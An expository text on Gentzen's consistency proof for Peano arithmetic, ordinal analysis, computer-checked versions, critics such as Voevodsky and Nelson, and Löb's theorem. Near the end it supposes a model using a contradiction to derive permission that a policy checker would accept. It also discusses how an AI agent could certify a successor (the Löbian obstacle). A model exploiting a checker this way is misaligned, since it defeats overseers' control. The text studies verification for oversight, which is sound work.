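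Gentzen's proof relies on the fact that no sequence of these ordinals can decrease forever. From ω, the next step down must be to some whole number, perhaps 5,000, and after that at most 5,000 steps remain. The proof of the Hauptsatz already used a descent of this kind. If a cut of degree d and height h is assigned the ordinal ω·d + h, then the step from (2, 8) to (1, 5000) in that proof goes from ω·2 + 8 down to ω + 5000.

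For larger ordinals, Chow argues by induction on the height of the tower. In a sequence that never rises, the leading exponents never rise either. They have shorter towers, so by the induction hypothesis they eventually settle on one value. After that, the number of copies of the leading term can fall only finitely often, so it settles too. The same then happens to each later exponent in turn. The settled exponents form a descending list of ordinals with shorter towers, so the list is finite, and the whole sequence is constant once the last term has settled.

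A sequence that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944 shows how an ordinal can fall while a number does not. The sequence starts with 3 written in base 2, as 2 + 1. Each round replaces the base everywhere with the next larger number and then subtracts 1, so the first round turns 2 + 1 into 3 + 1 and then into 3. Replacing the base with ω gives the ordinal for each value, which falls from ω + 1 to ω in this round while the number stays at 3.

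| Base | Value in that base | Value | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the base leaves the ordinal as it was, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The values stay at 3 for three rows, but the ordinals fall at every step, so the sequence must end. Starting from 4, the sequence begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and reaches 0 only when the base is 3·2^402653211 − 1, a number with more than 121 million digits. Its ordinals begin ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, and fall all the way. (In base notation one also rewrites the exponents, so 4 is 2^2 and becomes 3^3 before the subtraction.)

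### Gentzen's reductions

In *A Possible and Necessary Consistency Proof*, Kanckos (2011) counts four consistency proofs by Gentzen. Gentzen withdrew the first in 1935, after Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays objected that it tacitly used the "fan theorem", a principle about branching trees. Bernays later retracted the objection, but Gentzen had already rewritten the proof with ordinals. That version appeared in 1936, followed in 1938 by a new version in the sequent calculus LK. A fourth paper, in 1943, settled how much of the ordinal argument can be formalized in PA.

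The idea of the 1938 proof is easiest to see in a simple case. Let A(x) be an equation. Suppose one part of a derivation uses induction to derive ⊢ ∀x A(x), another derives A(5) ⊢ and hence ∀x A(x) ⊢, and a cut joins them to give the empty sequent. The second part uses only the instance A(5), so we can cut on A(5) instead. An induction with t = 5 derives ⊢ A(5), and unfolding this induction gives a chain: ⊢ A(0), then A(0) ⊢ A(1), and so on up to A(4) ⊢ A(5), and finally A(5) ⊢. No induction is left, and the chain contains only equations between particular numbers. The sequents in the chain cannot all be true, but rules applied to true equations derive only true sequents, so the supposed derivation cannot exist.

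In general A contains quantifiers, and one pass is not enough. Gentzen works on the lower end of the derivation, the part below all the logical rules, which contains only cuts, structural rules and inductions. The empty sequent has no variables, so he can put 0 for any variable there that no rule needs. The reduction then goes as follows:

1. If there is an induction in this part, take one with no other induction below it. Its term t now denotes a particular number, so cuts can replace the induction as above.
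2. Otherwise, clear away weakenings and trivial axioms. If no logical rules remain anywhere, the derivation contains only equations between numbers, and calculation shows that it cannot end in the empty sequent.
3. If there are logical rules higher up, some cut in the lower part has a formula that logical rules introduced on both sides, for example ∀x A(x), with the instance A(5) on the right. Make two copies of the derivation around this cut. Let the first copy derive A(5) as an extra formula on the right, and let the second keep A(5) as an extra assumption on the left. Then join the copies by a cut on A(5).

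The cut on ∀x A(x) remains in both copies after this last step, but each copy has one fewer logical rule above it. The new derivation may be nearly twice as large as the old one, so we cannot use its size to show that the process is making progress.

Gentzen therefore gave every derivation an ordinal below ε₀. In Gaisi Takeuti's textbook *Proof Theory* (1975), the ordinals of a cut's premises are added by merging their normal forms. At places below the most complex cuts, the assignment also raises ω to the power of the ordinal so far, which makes up for the copying. Suppose the old derivation had ω^6 at such a place, and each of the two new copies has ω^5. Together the copies have ω^5·2, which is less than ω^6. The same holds whenever the exponents fall, because no finite number of copies of a lower power of ω adds up to a higher one.

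Each induction gets an ordinal larger than that of any of its unfoldings. If the premise has ordinal 5, the induction has at least ω. Unfolding it at t = 3 gives three copies of the premise, with a total ordinal of 15, and unfolding it at t = 1,000,000 gives a total of 5,000,000. Both totals are below ω.

So every derivation of the empty sequent leads to another with a smaller ordinal, and a contradiction in PA would make the ordinals decrease forever. Freund (2018), in *Consistency of PA, again*, confirms that primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) can prove that if PA is inconsistent, some Turing machine lists an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. The only further assumption needed to prove PA consistent is that no Turing machine does this.

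The 1938 proof reduces cuts and inductions in the lower part of a supposed derivation of the empty sequent. It does not establish cut elimination for PA, and an ordinary theorem that begins with "for all" may still need its inductions. The method extends somewhat beyond contradictions. Toppel (2011), in *Syntactical Consistency Proofs for Term Induction Revisited*, uses it to show that if a theory of this kind derives a statement that some number passes a computable test, it can derive the statement without induction. Toppel also points out that Gentzen's method requires only that the other axioms be universal statements ("for all x, …").

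Yasugi (1980), in *Gentzen Reduction Revisited*, recommends the 1936 proof because it reduces arbitrary derivations, while the 1938 version starts from supposedly contradictory ones. Szabo (1967), in *Gentzen's Consistency Proofs*, explains that each provable statement has a reduction rule, which Gentzen considered its "finitist sense". The rule for ∀x A(x) must work for any number chosen for x. According to Bill Tait, in *Gentzen's consistency proof*, Gentzen in effect computed better and better approximations to a cut-free derivation with infinitely many branches. Kurt Schütte later based a simpler proof on such infinite derivations.

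### The version with an infinite rule

Schütte's calculus replaces ∀-right by the ω-rule, which derives Γ ⊢ Δ, ∀x A(x) from the infinitely many premises Γ ⊢ Δ, A(0); Γ ⊢ Δ, A(1); Γ ⊢ Δ, A(2); and so on. There are no free variables. A sequent is an axiom if it has a true equation between numbers on the right of ⊢ or a false one on the left. A derivation is a tree that may have infinitely many branches, each of them finite. No one could write out such an infinite tree, but a finite program can compute any part of it.

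Each derivation has two measures. Its height is an ordinal, 0 for an axiom and otherwise the smallest ordinal greater than the heights of all the premises (structural rules do not count). Its cut rank is the smallest whole number greater than the degree of every cut formula, so a derivation of rank 0 has no cuts. In one respect, Toppel prefers this way of assigning ordinals to Gentzen's, because the ordinals come from the shape of the tree, whereas Gentzen's proof requires knowing beforehand that ε₀ is the right choice.

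The first step is to translate PA into the new calculus. If S is the induction step ∀x(A(x) → A(x+1)), then for each number n we can derive A(0), S ⊢ A(n) by applying the step n times, without cuts and in finite height. The ω-rule then combines these derivations into a derivation of A(0), S ⊢ ∀x A(x). The heights of the premises are finite but have no finite bound, so the height of the conclusion is ω. These infinitely many finite branches replace the rule of induction, which the new calculus omits.

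Everything else in a PA derivation adds only finitely many steps and cuts. In Pohlers's *Introduction to Ordinal Analysis* (2015), the whole induction axiom has height ω+3, and every theorem of PA has a translation of height at most ω+ω and finite cut rank.

The second step lowers the cut rank. Consider a cut on ∀x A(x). The derivation of its left premise contains a derivation of A(n) for every n, because the ω-rule has a premise for each n. In the derivation of the right premise, the formula was introduced from particular instances, perhaps A(5) at one place and A(8) at another, and a contraction later merged the copies of ∀x A(x). Cuts on A(5) and A(8) at those places can replace the cut on ∀x A(x). The procedure only has to pick the branch for the relevant number, instead of substituting a term for a variable as in pure logic.

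This grafts the left-hand derivation onto the right-hand one, so their heights add up. To lower the rank of a whole derivation, we start at the top and work down. If the premises of a cut have already grown to height 2^β each, grafting one onto the other gives height 2^β + 2^β = 2^(β+1). A derivation of height α therefore grows to at most 2^α when its rank falls by one. *A Formally Verified Constructive Proof of the Consistency of Peano Arithmetic* (Bryce and Goré, 2026) has the same bound in a computer-checked version. Pohlers uses the slightly looser bound ω^α. With either bound, lowering the rank finitely many times from a starting height below ω+ω gives a finite tower of exponentials, so the final height stays below ε₀.

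As an example, let A(x) be 0 + x = x. PA's axioms give x + 0 = x directly, but 0 + x = x needs induction. After translation:

1. A(0), S ⊢ ∀x A(x) has height ω.
2. A cut with ⊢ A(0) gives S ⊢ ∀x A(x), with height ω+1.
3. A cut with ⊢ S gives ⊢ ∀x A(x), with height ω+2.

The cut formula S has degree 2, because it contains "for all" and "if … then". The cut rank is therefore 3, and three rounds are needed. In ordinal arithmetic 2^ω is the first ordinal above 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is ω. The bounds on the height are:

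- after one round, 2^(ω+2) = ω·4
- after two rounds, 2^(ω·4) = ω^4
- after three rounds, 2^(ω^4) = ω^(ω^3)

In the branch for each n, the first round replaces the cut on S with cuts on A(0) → A(1), A(1) → A(2) and so on. The second turns these into cuts on equations, and the third removes those because calculation shows that the equations are true. The result is a single use of the ω-rule on the axioms 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on. Its height is 1, far below the bound, because the bound must cover every derivation with the original height and rank.

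The last step repeats the argument from pure logic. The new axioms are nonempty sequents and the ω-rule leaves ∀x A(x) in its conclusion, so the empty sequent still has no cut-free derivation. If PA derived a contradiction, translating the proof and eliminating its cuts would give such a derivation, with height below ε₀. PA is therefore consistent.

The infinite calculus has full cut elimination, but this result does not carry over to PA, because the cut-free tree for a PA theorem is usually infinite and so is not a derivation in PA.

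### What the theorem says

PRA, together with transfinite induction up to ε₀ for quantifier-free formulas, proves the consistency formula Con(PA). Transfinite induction up to ε₀ is the principle that if a property P of ordinal notations holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then P holds of every ordinal below ε₀. "Quantifier-free" limits P to properties that, as Kanckos puts it, a bounded computation can verify in each case. For the infinite calculus, one must also represent the infinite trees by programs, because PRA cannot refer to them directly.

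This is compatible with Gödel's second theorem because PA cannot derive the added principle. The combined theory proves Con(PA), which PA does not, but it lacks PA's induction for formulas with quantifiers, so it is not simply stronger than PA. Chow stresses this point to counter the common belief that a consistency proof must use a system that includes the one it proves consistent. Logicians disagree about whether someone who doubts PA should trust induction up to ε₀.

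### How far PA itself can go

Gentzen's 1943 paper showed that PA derives transfinite induction up to every particular ordinal below ε₀, such as ω^ω or ω^(ω^ω), but not up to ε₀ itself.

The positive half uses the same device as the short derivations of I(N) for enormous N, where a formula J allowed larger steps. Call a property X progressive if it holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones. Following Pohlers, let J(α) mean that, for every ξ, if X holds of all ordinals below ξ, then it holds of all ordinals below ξ + ω^α. If X is progressive, so is J. For α = 0, the only new ordinal is ξ itself. PA proves the step from α to α+1 by ordinary induction on the number of times ω^α is added, and for a limit such as ω it combines the smaller cases.

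So if PA can derive transfinite induction up to α for every formula, applying it to J gives J(α). Taking ξ to be 0 then gives X for all ordinals below ω^α. Ordinary induction covers ω, and repeating the argument extends transfinite induction to ω^ω, then ω^(ω^ω), and so on through every finite tower. But each step requires induction on a formula with more quantifiers. A single derivation is finite, so the complexity of its formulas is bounded, and this method never yields one derivation covering all the towers.

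PA cannot prove transfinite induction up to ε₀, because it could then carry out Gentzen's proof and derive its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Pohlers also gives a direct argument from the infinite calculus. If transfinite induction along an ordering has a cut-free derivation, the length of the ordering is at most 2 to the power of about the derivation's height. Every theorem of PA has a cut-free derivation of height below ε₀, so PA can prove transfinite induction only for orderings shorter than ε₀.

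Logicians therefore call ε₀ the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA and use such ordinals to compare the strength of theories. The comparison depends on writing the ordinals in a natural way. Toppel reports Georg Kreisel's observation that an artificially chosen ordering of length only ω is enough to prove the consistency of any consistent theory whose axioms a machine can list. The length ω would then not measure the theory's strength.

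In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris used Gentzen's results to show that PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 (Goodstein's theorem). For any particular starting number, PA can in principle prove that the sequence reaches 0 by calculating its terms.

### Computer-checked versions

A long proof with delicate bookkeeping is a good candidate for a proof assistant. *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* (O'Connor, 2005) included a proof that PA is consistent, as part of a development of Gödel's first theorem in Coq (now called Rocq). Gentzen's method took longer to formalize. *Formally Verifying Peano Arithmetic* (Sinclaire, 2019), a master's thesis at Boise State University, began a Coq version based on the infinite calculus, but left the implementation incomplete and described the remaining work as "largely routine".

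Bryce and Goré took over the code, which still needed considerable work, and finished it in 2023 in a student project at the Australian National University. They released a draft in February 2026. Sinclaire had defined the language and the derivation trees and proved some preliminary results, but the cut-elimination argument, induction over the ordinals and the translation of PA were missing. Some of the existing definitions were also wrong. Ordinal exponentiation behaved incorrectly, and several rules that should have raised the height of a derivation did not.

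To complete the proof, Bryce and Goré also had to calculate the heights of the derivations that translate PA's axioms, which they found missing from two standard textbooks. These heights matter because the ω-rule joins infinitely many premises, and a single ordinal below ε₀ must bound the heights of them all. For the law of excluded middle, they calculated a height of at most 2n+1 for a formula with n logical symbols. This bound is the same for every instance A(0), A(1), A(2), …, so the ω-rule can combine them. They also found an edge case in which an extra weakening broke the bound of 2^α, and they restored the bound by counting one form of cut as two steps.

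The completed code checks the version with the ω-rule rather than Gentzen's own reductions of 1936 or 1938. Its result also differs from the theorem about PRA, because Coq's logic is far stronger than PRA and Bryce and Goré prove induction over the ordinals inside Coq instead of assuming it. Anyone who relies on the result must therefore trust Coq's logic or inspect the proof to see how little of that logic it needs.

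In *Proof theory and Gentzen's consistency proof in assistants*, a discussion started by Tlön Uqbar (2026), James Hanson drew the same distinction for Lean. Proving PA consistent in Lean is fairly easy, because Lean has a type of natural numbers and one can check that they satisfy the axioms. This argument by interpretation uses much more than Gentzen did. To verify Gentzen's theorem, one would have to work in a proof assistant that can be restricted to PRA with the ordinal principle, or prove inside Lean that this weak theory derives Con(PA). Hanson thought both would be hard. Another participant suggested formalising the result that ε₀ measures the strength of PA, which would avoid coding derivations as numbers. Nobody in the discussion named a finished Lean version of Gentzen's proof.

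## Judging what Gentzen's proof assumes

Gentzen's proof shows that PA is consistent if primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) with quantifier-free induction up to ε₀ is consistent. Baez (2011) points out in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* that if someone derived a contradiction in PA, Gentzen's reasoning would still contain no mistake, but the theory he reasoned in would be inconsistent too. That theory would prove that PA has a contradiction, because PRA can verify any particular derivation by calculation, and it would also prove, by Gentzen's argument, that PA has none.

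So nobody can reasonably be more confident in Gentzen's assumptions than in PA, but the proof can still change what someone believes about PA. Suppose that before reading it, an assessor is 99% sure that the assumptions are consistent and 95% sure that PA is. If they remain 99% sure of the assumptions, they must become at least 99% sure that PA is consistent. If they had started out only 90% sure of the assumptions, they would have learned nothing about PA from the proof. The proof's value therefore depends on how believable its assumptions are on their own merits.

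Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2011), in *Voevodsky*, asked whether Gentzen's theory is sound as well as consistent, since a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. By Hilbert's argument about false sums, consistency is enough to trust the theory's proof of Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Con(PA) were false, a calculation would refute it. Gentzen's theory could carry out that calculation, so it would prove both Con(PA) and its negation.

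### Comparing the two theories

PA allows induction for every formula in its language, but only along the natural numbers, a sequence of length ω. Gentzen's theory allows induction along a much longer ordering, but only for properties that a bounded computation can check in each case. "Program p halts within n steps" is such a property, but "program p halts on every input" is not, because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which p stops.

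PA's induction covers formulas with any number of alternations between "for all" and "there is". To use it, one has to believe that such a formula is definitely true or false of each number, even when no program could find out which. The easiest consistency proof for PA, which relies on its axioms being true of the natural numbers, requires the same belief, but Gentzen's proof does not.

Neither theory contains the other, but the consistency of Gentzen's theory is the stronger assumption. It implies the consistency of PA by elementary reasoning. The same reasoning cannot establish the converse, because Gentzen's theory would then prove its own consistency.

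A more cautious reading assumes less, because any supposed derivation of a contradiction in PA has one particular ordinal below ε₀, and refuting it takes induction only up to that ordinal. Parsons, in *Could PA be inconsistent?*, suggests treating Gentzen's result as a relative consistency proof, which shows that PA is consistent if PRA with induction up to each specific ordinal below ε₀ is consistent. PA proves all of those inductions, so this theory is part of PA. Anyone who suspects that PA is inconsistent must then suspect the same of a part in which induction applies only to quantifier-free formulas. Parsons thought this would be harder to argue, but did not know how much harder. The relative consistency result is probably the clearest thing an assessor gains from Gentzen, because it shows that PA's most contested principle, induction on formulas with quantifiers, adds no risk of contradiction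 to that of the quantifier-free part.

### Why descents end

Gentzen's extra assumption is that no program lists an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. The argument for it uses induction on the height of the tower of exponents. One step in this argument goes beyond finitary reasoning, and a small case is enough to show that step.

In a sequence of ordinals ω·a + b that never rises, where a and b are natural numbers, a never rises either, so it is eventually constant. From that point on b cannot rise, so it is eventually constant too, and so is the whole sequence.

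The step "from some point on they stay the same" needs scrutiny. Consider a program that prints 1 over and over while a second program is running, and prints 0 forever once the second program has halted. Its output never rises, so it settles. But to know that it has settled on 1, we would have to know that the second program runs forever, and no general method can decide that. The claim that a settling point exists has the form "there is a position such that, for all later positions, the value is the same", which is about infinitely many values. As the towers grow, the argument applies this claim to sequences defined from earlier settling points, so the claims contain more and more nested quantifiers.

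Chow separates three versions of the theorem. The broadest covers every infinite sequence, so it assumes the idea of an arbitrary infinite sequence. The second covers sequences that a formula of arithmetic defines. PA can prove this version for each formula and each tower height separately, but not for all heights at once. The third covers only sequences that a program produces, and it is all that Gentzen needs. A finitist can understand it because it refers only to programs and finite lists, though the known justifications seem to rely on settling points.

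PRA alone proves quantifier-free induction up to each ordinal below ω^ω, and most logicians would put the limit of finitary reasoning there. Hilbert's school was less strict. Zach (2001) found in *The Practice of Finitism* that Ackermann's consistency proofs of the 1920s used transfinite induction much like Gentzen's, and that the school accepted it as finitary at the time. Gentzen argued that his induction was more complicated than the argument that a descending sequence of whole numbers must end, but the same in character.

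Pratt (2011), in *comment on the video of the lecture by Voevodsky at IAS*, gives another reason for confidence. The ordinals below ε₀ can be pictured as finite trees, which have one natural ordering of length ω and another of length ε₀. This makes these ordinals as concrete as whole numbers, but it does not show that every descending sequence in the longer ordering ends, which is the point in dispute.

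### Voevodsky's objection and Chow's reply

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, criticized the proof in a 2010 lecture at the Institute, *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?* By Chow's account, he said that Gentzen's only justification for claiming that every descent ends was that it was self-evident. He found this suspicious, because Gödel's theorem shows that the usual induction techniques cannot prove the claim. He also said he seriously suspected that someone might one day find a contradiction in PA.

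Voevodsky explained himself further in letters to the logician Harvey Friedman, who published them with his permission in *Voevodsky corr051711,11:12AM-052511,7:53AM* (Friedman, 2011). He wrote that accepted mathematical principles are "no more reliable in terms of consistency than PA", and that a contradiction should be easier to find in principles that prove PA consistent than in PA itself. He also wrote that there was no mathematical proof that the descents end. Friedman replied that they can be proved to end using the infinite Ramsey theorem, a standard result about patterns in infinite sets. Voevodsky conceded that he had been "sloppy" but kept his general position. He added that a proof of PA's inconsistency was beyond current mathematics.

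Chow replies that Gentzen gave an inductive argument, unremarkable by normal standards, rather than appealing to self-evidence. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour used a far stronger induction to prove the Graph Minor Theorem, and nobody seems to have rejected their theorem for that reason. Chow can make sense of the objection only if Voevodsky assumed that a consistency proof must use a theory strictly weaker than the one it is about. Gödel's theorem does rule out such a proof. But then the objection applies to every consistency proof and has nothing to do with PA or ε₀ in particular.

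Chow allows that Voevodsky may have had a narrower complaint. Someone might accept that the statement about descents is finitary but object that its justification is not. This view is defensible, but it could make many routine inductions in mathematics suspect. Or someone might object that the proof gives no way to compute the settling point. A mathematician who rejects everything uncomputable is left with roughly the system RCA₀. It cannot prove PA consistent, but it also cannot prove the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence.

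The reply answers the demand for a strictly weaker theory, but it does not answer a milder demand. In the discussion below Corfield's *Voevodsky on FOM* (2011), Peter LeFanu Lumsdaine argued that a proof of Con(PA) strengthens our confidence only if the theory behind it is "more obviously secure" than PA. A consistency proof could meet that standard, but Lumsdaine thought that none he had seen did, though he called the criterion subjective. Mathematicians' routine acceptance of a principle does not show that it is safer than PA.

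Chow and Friedman do show how much someone who doubts PA's consistency has to give up. Friedman pointed out that a contradiction in PA would yield a refutation, from very weak axioms, of the statement that every bounded sequence of rational numbers has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. When he asked Voevodsky whether he was willing to contemplate that, Voevodsky replied that he had no position on it.

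### Nelson's doubts

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, doubted even PRA. He held that the only justification for induction is the belief that all the numbers already exist as a completed infinity. One of his examples is superexponentiation, which builds towers of powers. Towers of 2, 3 and 4 twos equal 4, 16 and 65,536. Finitists believe that the rules for this operation always lead to a definite number. Nelson called the argument for this circular, because the number of steps needed for a long chain of such operations can itself be written only with superexponentiation.

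Nelson thought the trouble began with ordinary exponentiation. In a passage quoted in *Exponentiation goes wrong first*, he attributes it to exponentiation not being associative: (2^2)^3 is 64, but 2^(2^3) is 256. As a result, we can show that any specific number is a safe exponent, but not that the safe exponents are closed under exponentiation. Cut elimination in pure logic can produce derivations as large as a tower of exponentials, so anyone who shares Nelson's doubt must also question the Hauptsatz.

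In September 2011 Nelson announced a proof that PA, and even a small fragment of PRA, is inconsistent. It relied on Gregory Chaitin's theorem that for every consistent theory T with enough arithmetic, there is a limit ℓ such that T never proves of any particular number that the shortest program printing it is longer than ℓ. The limit depends on T, because it must exceed the length of a program that checks T's derivations.

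Nelson applied one limit to many restricted versions of a single theory, each with its own bounds on how complex a derivation could be. In the discussion Baez had started, Terence Tao objected that a restricted version can need a longer checker than the full theory, because the checker has to contain the bounds. The argument used more than 2^ℓ restricted versions, too many for programs of length ℓ to describe. A checker without bounds would stay short, but then the argument would have to assume that the whole theory was consistent, which Nelson could not do. Nelson disagreed at first, but on October 1 he wrote that Tao was right and withdrew the claim. Daniel Tausk had found the error independently.

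The failure of one attempt is weak evidence that PA is consistent, and it does not affect Nelson's philosophical doubts. If he had succeeded, no argument about ε₀ could have saved Gentzen's proof, because PRA itself would have been inconsistent.

Treating mathematics as a game with meaningless symbols does not easily avoid the question either. Chow imagines a strict formalist who takes this view, and a program that searches for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². Most people conclude that the search will never succeed, because √2 has been proved irrational, but the strict formalist is not entitled to that conclusion. A safety certificate is the same kind of prediction, that a checker will never accept certain derivations, so anyone who wants one has already decided to trust some mathematics about symbols.

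### Induction to ω by induction to ε₀

Franks (2011), in *comment on the video of the lecture by Voevodsky at IAS*, attributes to André Weil the joke that Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic, that is, of induction up to ω, using induction up to ε₀. The French logician Jean-Yves Girard told the joke in a 1982 lecture, printed in Bouleau, Girard and Louveau's *cinq conférences sur l'indécidabilité* (2007), and gave an answer he took from Georg Kreisel. The answer is that the induction up to ω applies to any statement, while the induction up to ε₀ applies only to statements without quantifiers.

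Girard accepted this as a legitimate extension of Hilbert's programme but thought it added little certainty. He found ordinary induction, even for arbitrary statements, closer to intuition than quantifier-free induction up to ε₀. An assessor who agrees is like the earlier one who was 90% sure of the assumptions and 95% sure of PA. The group of French mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki took a similar view. They called the certainty of such proofs "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician", in a passage quoted in *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (Ozawa, 2021).

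Gentzen's method replaces assumptions about which sets exist with assumptions about which orderings have no infinite descents. Girard summed up this exchange as "one quantifier = one exponential". He explained that two principles are equivalent in elementary mathematics. The first is that for every set of pairs (x, y) of numbers, there is a set of all the x that occur in them. Deciding whether a given x belongs to that set may require searching through every y, so this principle corresponds to the quantifier "there is". The second is that if an ordering α has no infinite descents, neither does 2^α. Anyone who knows α can construct 2^α mechanically, and the only open question is whether its descents still end.

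Kreisel remarked that doubts about consistency are more doubtful than consistency itself. According to Encyclopedia.com's article *Proof Theory*, from the early 1950s he urged proof theorists to pursue mathematical aims instead of foundational ones. He wanted their work to produce by-products that are interesting whatever one thinks about consistency. One such by-product is that if PA proves that a program halts on every input, then a function defined by recursion along some ordinal below ε₀ bounds its running time. The lengths of Goodstein sequences outgrow every such function, which is another way to show that PA cannot prove that they all end. An overseer who receives a proof in PA that a monitoring program always halts therefore also gets a bound on its running time, though the bound may be far too large to be useful.

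### Naming the assumption

A certificate that reads only "PA has been proved consistent" omits the proof's assumptions, which differ from one proof to another and are what the assessor most needs to know.

| Proof that PA is consistent | What the assessor must accept |
|---|---|
| PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers | Every formula of arithmetic is definitely true or false of each number |
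| Gentzen's proof | PRA, and that no program lists an infinite descent below ε₀ |
| Friedman's argument | Some very weak axioms, and the statement about bounded sequences of rationals |
| Bryce and Goré's computer-checked proof | The logic of the proof assistant Coq |

Someone who finds the natural numbers clear can cite the first and gains little from the second. Someone who doubts that complicated formulas have definite truth values should prefer Gentzen's, and the certificate might then read: "PA derives no contradiction, provided that no program lists an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. We accept this because it concerns only finite lists that a program can compare, and because an induction on the height of the lists supports it." A reader who disagrees can then dispute that specific reason.

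A checker accepts only files up to some size, so it would be enough for an assessor to know that no contradiction in PA has a derivation shorter than some large n. An assessor who doubts PA would want this proved in a weaker theory, but Chow reports a conjecture by Pavel Pudlák and others that the length of such proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. If the conjecture is true, a proof short enough to check would exclude only contradictions much shorter than itself.

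Chow expects that if someone found a contradiction in PA, mathematicians would analyse it and move to another system. An overseer may not get that chance, because a model that found the contradiction first could use it to derive permission for anything, and the checker would accept each derivation as correct.

That is a reason to certify the weakest theory that suffices. The file store's policy has no induction, so its consistency does not depend on ε₀. If an overseer needs induction only for properties that a computation can check, PRA may be enough. Girard's lecture explains that the Hauptsatz reduces any contradiction in PRA to a chain of equations between calculations, so the consistency proof then needs to assume only that every such calculation has a definite value. Nelson would have rejected even that assumption, but most assessors will find it much easier to believe than one about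 ε₀.

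## Whether a system can certify itself or its successor

Every consistency proof for PA described so far uses an assumption that PA does not derive. Gödel's second theorem rules out the most direct way for a system to certify itself instead. In 1955 Martin Löb published a more general theorem, which also rules out the most direct way for an AI agent to certify its successor.

### Löb's theorem

Let F be a system that meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem, and write □A for Prov(A), the formula which expresses that A has a derivation in F. In this notation, the derivability conditions from Gödel's theorem are:

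- If F derives A, it derives □A.
- F derives □A → □□A.
- F derives □(A → B) → (□A → □B).

The formula □A → A expresses that if F derives A, then A is true. Anyone who relies on F believes this for every A, but by Löb's theorem, F derives the formula only when it already derives A.

Freund (2023), in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, starts the proof from a formula L that refers to itself. L amounts to "if this formula has a derivation, then A", and F derives that L holds exactly when □L → A does. Suppose F also derives □A → A. It then derives each of these lines:

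1. L → (□L → A), by the choice of L
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by the first condition
3. □L → □(□L → A), from line 2 by the third condition
4. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 by the third condition
5. □L → □A, from line 4, because the second condition gives □L → □□L
6. □L → A, from line 5 and □A → A
7. L, from line 6 by the choice of L
8. □L, from line 7 by the first condition
9. A, from lines 6 and 8

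Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the formula □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(F), the statement that 0 = 1 has no derivation in F. If F derived Con(F), it would therefore derive 0 = 1.

If a system covered by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem proved its own consistency, we would know that it was inconsistent. Some systems escape the theorem, for example because they contain too little arithmetic, but even there a self-proof is weak evidence, because an inconsistent system derives every formula, including the one expressing its consistency. Freund remarks that we would not gain much from a theory that proves its own consistency, and prefers to interpret the theorem to mean that no theory proves the consistency of a stronger one.

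### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the agent that runs the file store can install a successor. The store's policy contains no arithmetic, so suppose too that the company has moved to a richer system F, in which safe(f) means that releasing f does no harm. The successor searches better than the agent, so the agent can't predict which files the successor will release. The agent knows only that the successor releases a file f after finding a derivation of safe(f) in F.

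The agent also acts only on what F derives, so before installing the successor it must derive that whatever the successor releases is safe. It can derive from the successor's design that if the successor releases f, then □safe(f). To conclude that f is safe, it also needs □safe(f) → safe(f). By Löb's theorem, F derives this implication only when it also derives safe(f). If F derived the implication for every file, it would therefore derive safe(keys). The agent would have to derive in advance that each file the successor might release is safe, and then it would have no use for a better successor.

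Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents like itself, so that the pattern repeats. Oddly, the agent itself acts on derivations in F but can't approve a successor that does the same.

The simplest remedy is a hierarchy of systems. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the axioms "if Tₙ derives A, then A" for every formula A. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on. But each generation reasons in a weaker system than the last, and an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor.

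Another remedy uses an endless chain of systems, each with a condition on its trust in the next. System n has the axioms "if no number up to n codes a contradiction in set theory, then whatever system n + 1 derives is true". For any particular n, a calculation establishes the condition, so every agent can approve a successor that uses the next system. If set theory is consistent, so are all these systems. But if we add the axiom that set theory is consistent, all the conditions hold at once and an argument like Löb's yields a contradiction. Each system therefore derives that set theory is *in*consistent. Agents of this kind could approve successors forever, but they would have to accept this conclusion, which their designers almost certainly think is false.

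In a third approach, parametric polymorphism, all the agents use one system whose level is an unspecified number κ, and a conclusion derived for κ counts as true for κ − 1. Parent and successor can then follow the same rules. They can show that things go well for κ handovers, but not how large κ is. People who trust the whole hierarchy can infer that things go well for any number of handovers, but only by reasoning outside the system.

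Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put part of this into practice in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL is higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as objects, and HOL4 is a proof assistant based on it. They implemented the principle "if HOL derives A, then A" in HOL4, assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists. This assumption lets them build a model of HOL inside HOL. Derivations preserve truth in the model, so any A that HOL derives is true there. For each A, their program then proves that A means the same inside the model as outside it.

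This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because HOL cannot derive the assumption about large sets. To cover a series of successors, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such sets and treat the level as a variable, much like κ above. A certificate for a successor would then have to include that hierarchy among its assumptions, and the hierarchy is a far stronger assumption than anything in Gentzen's proof.

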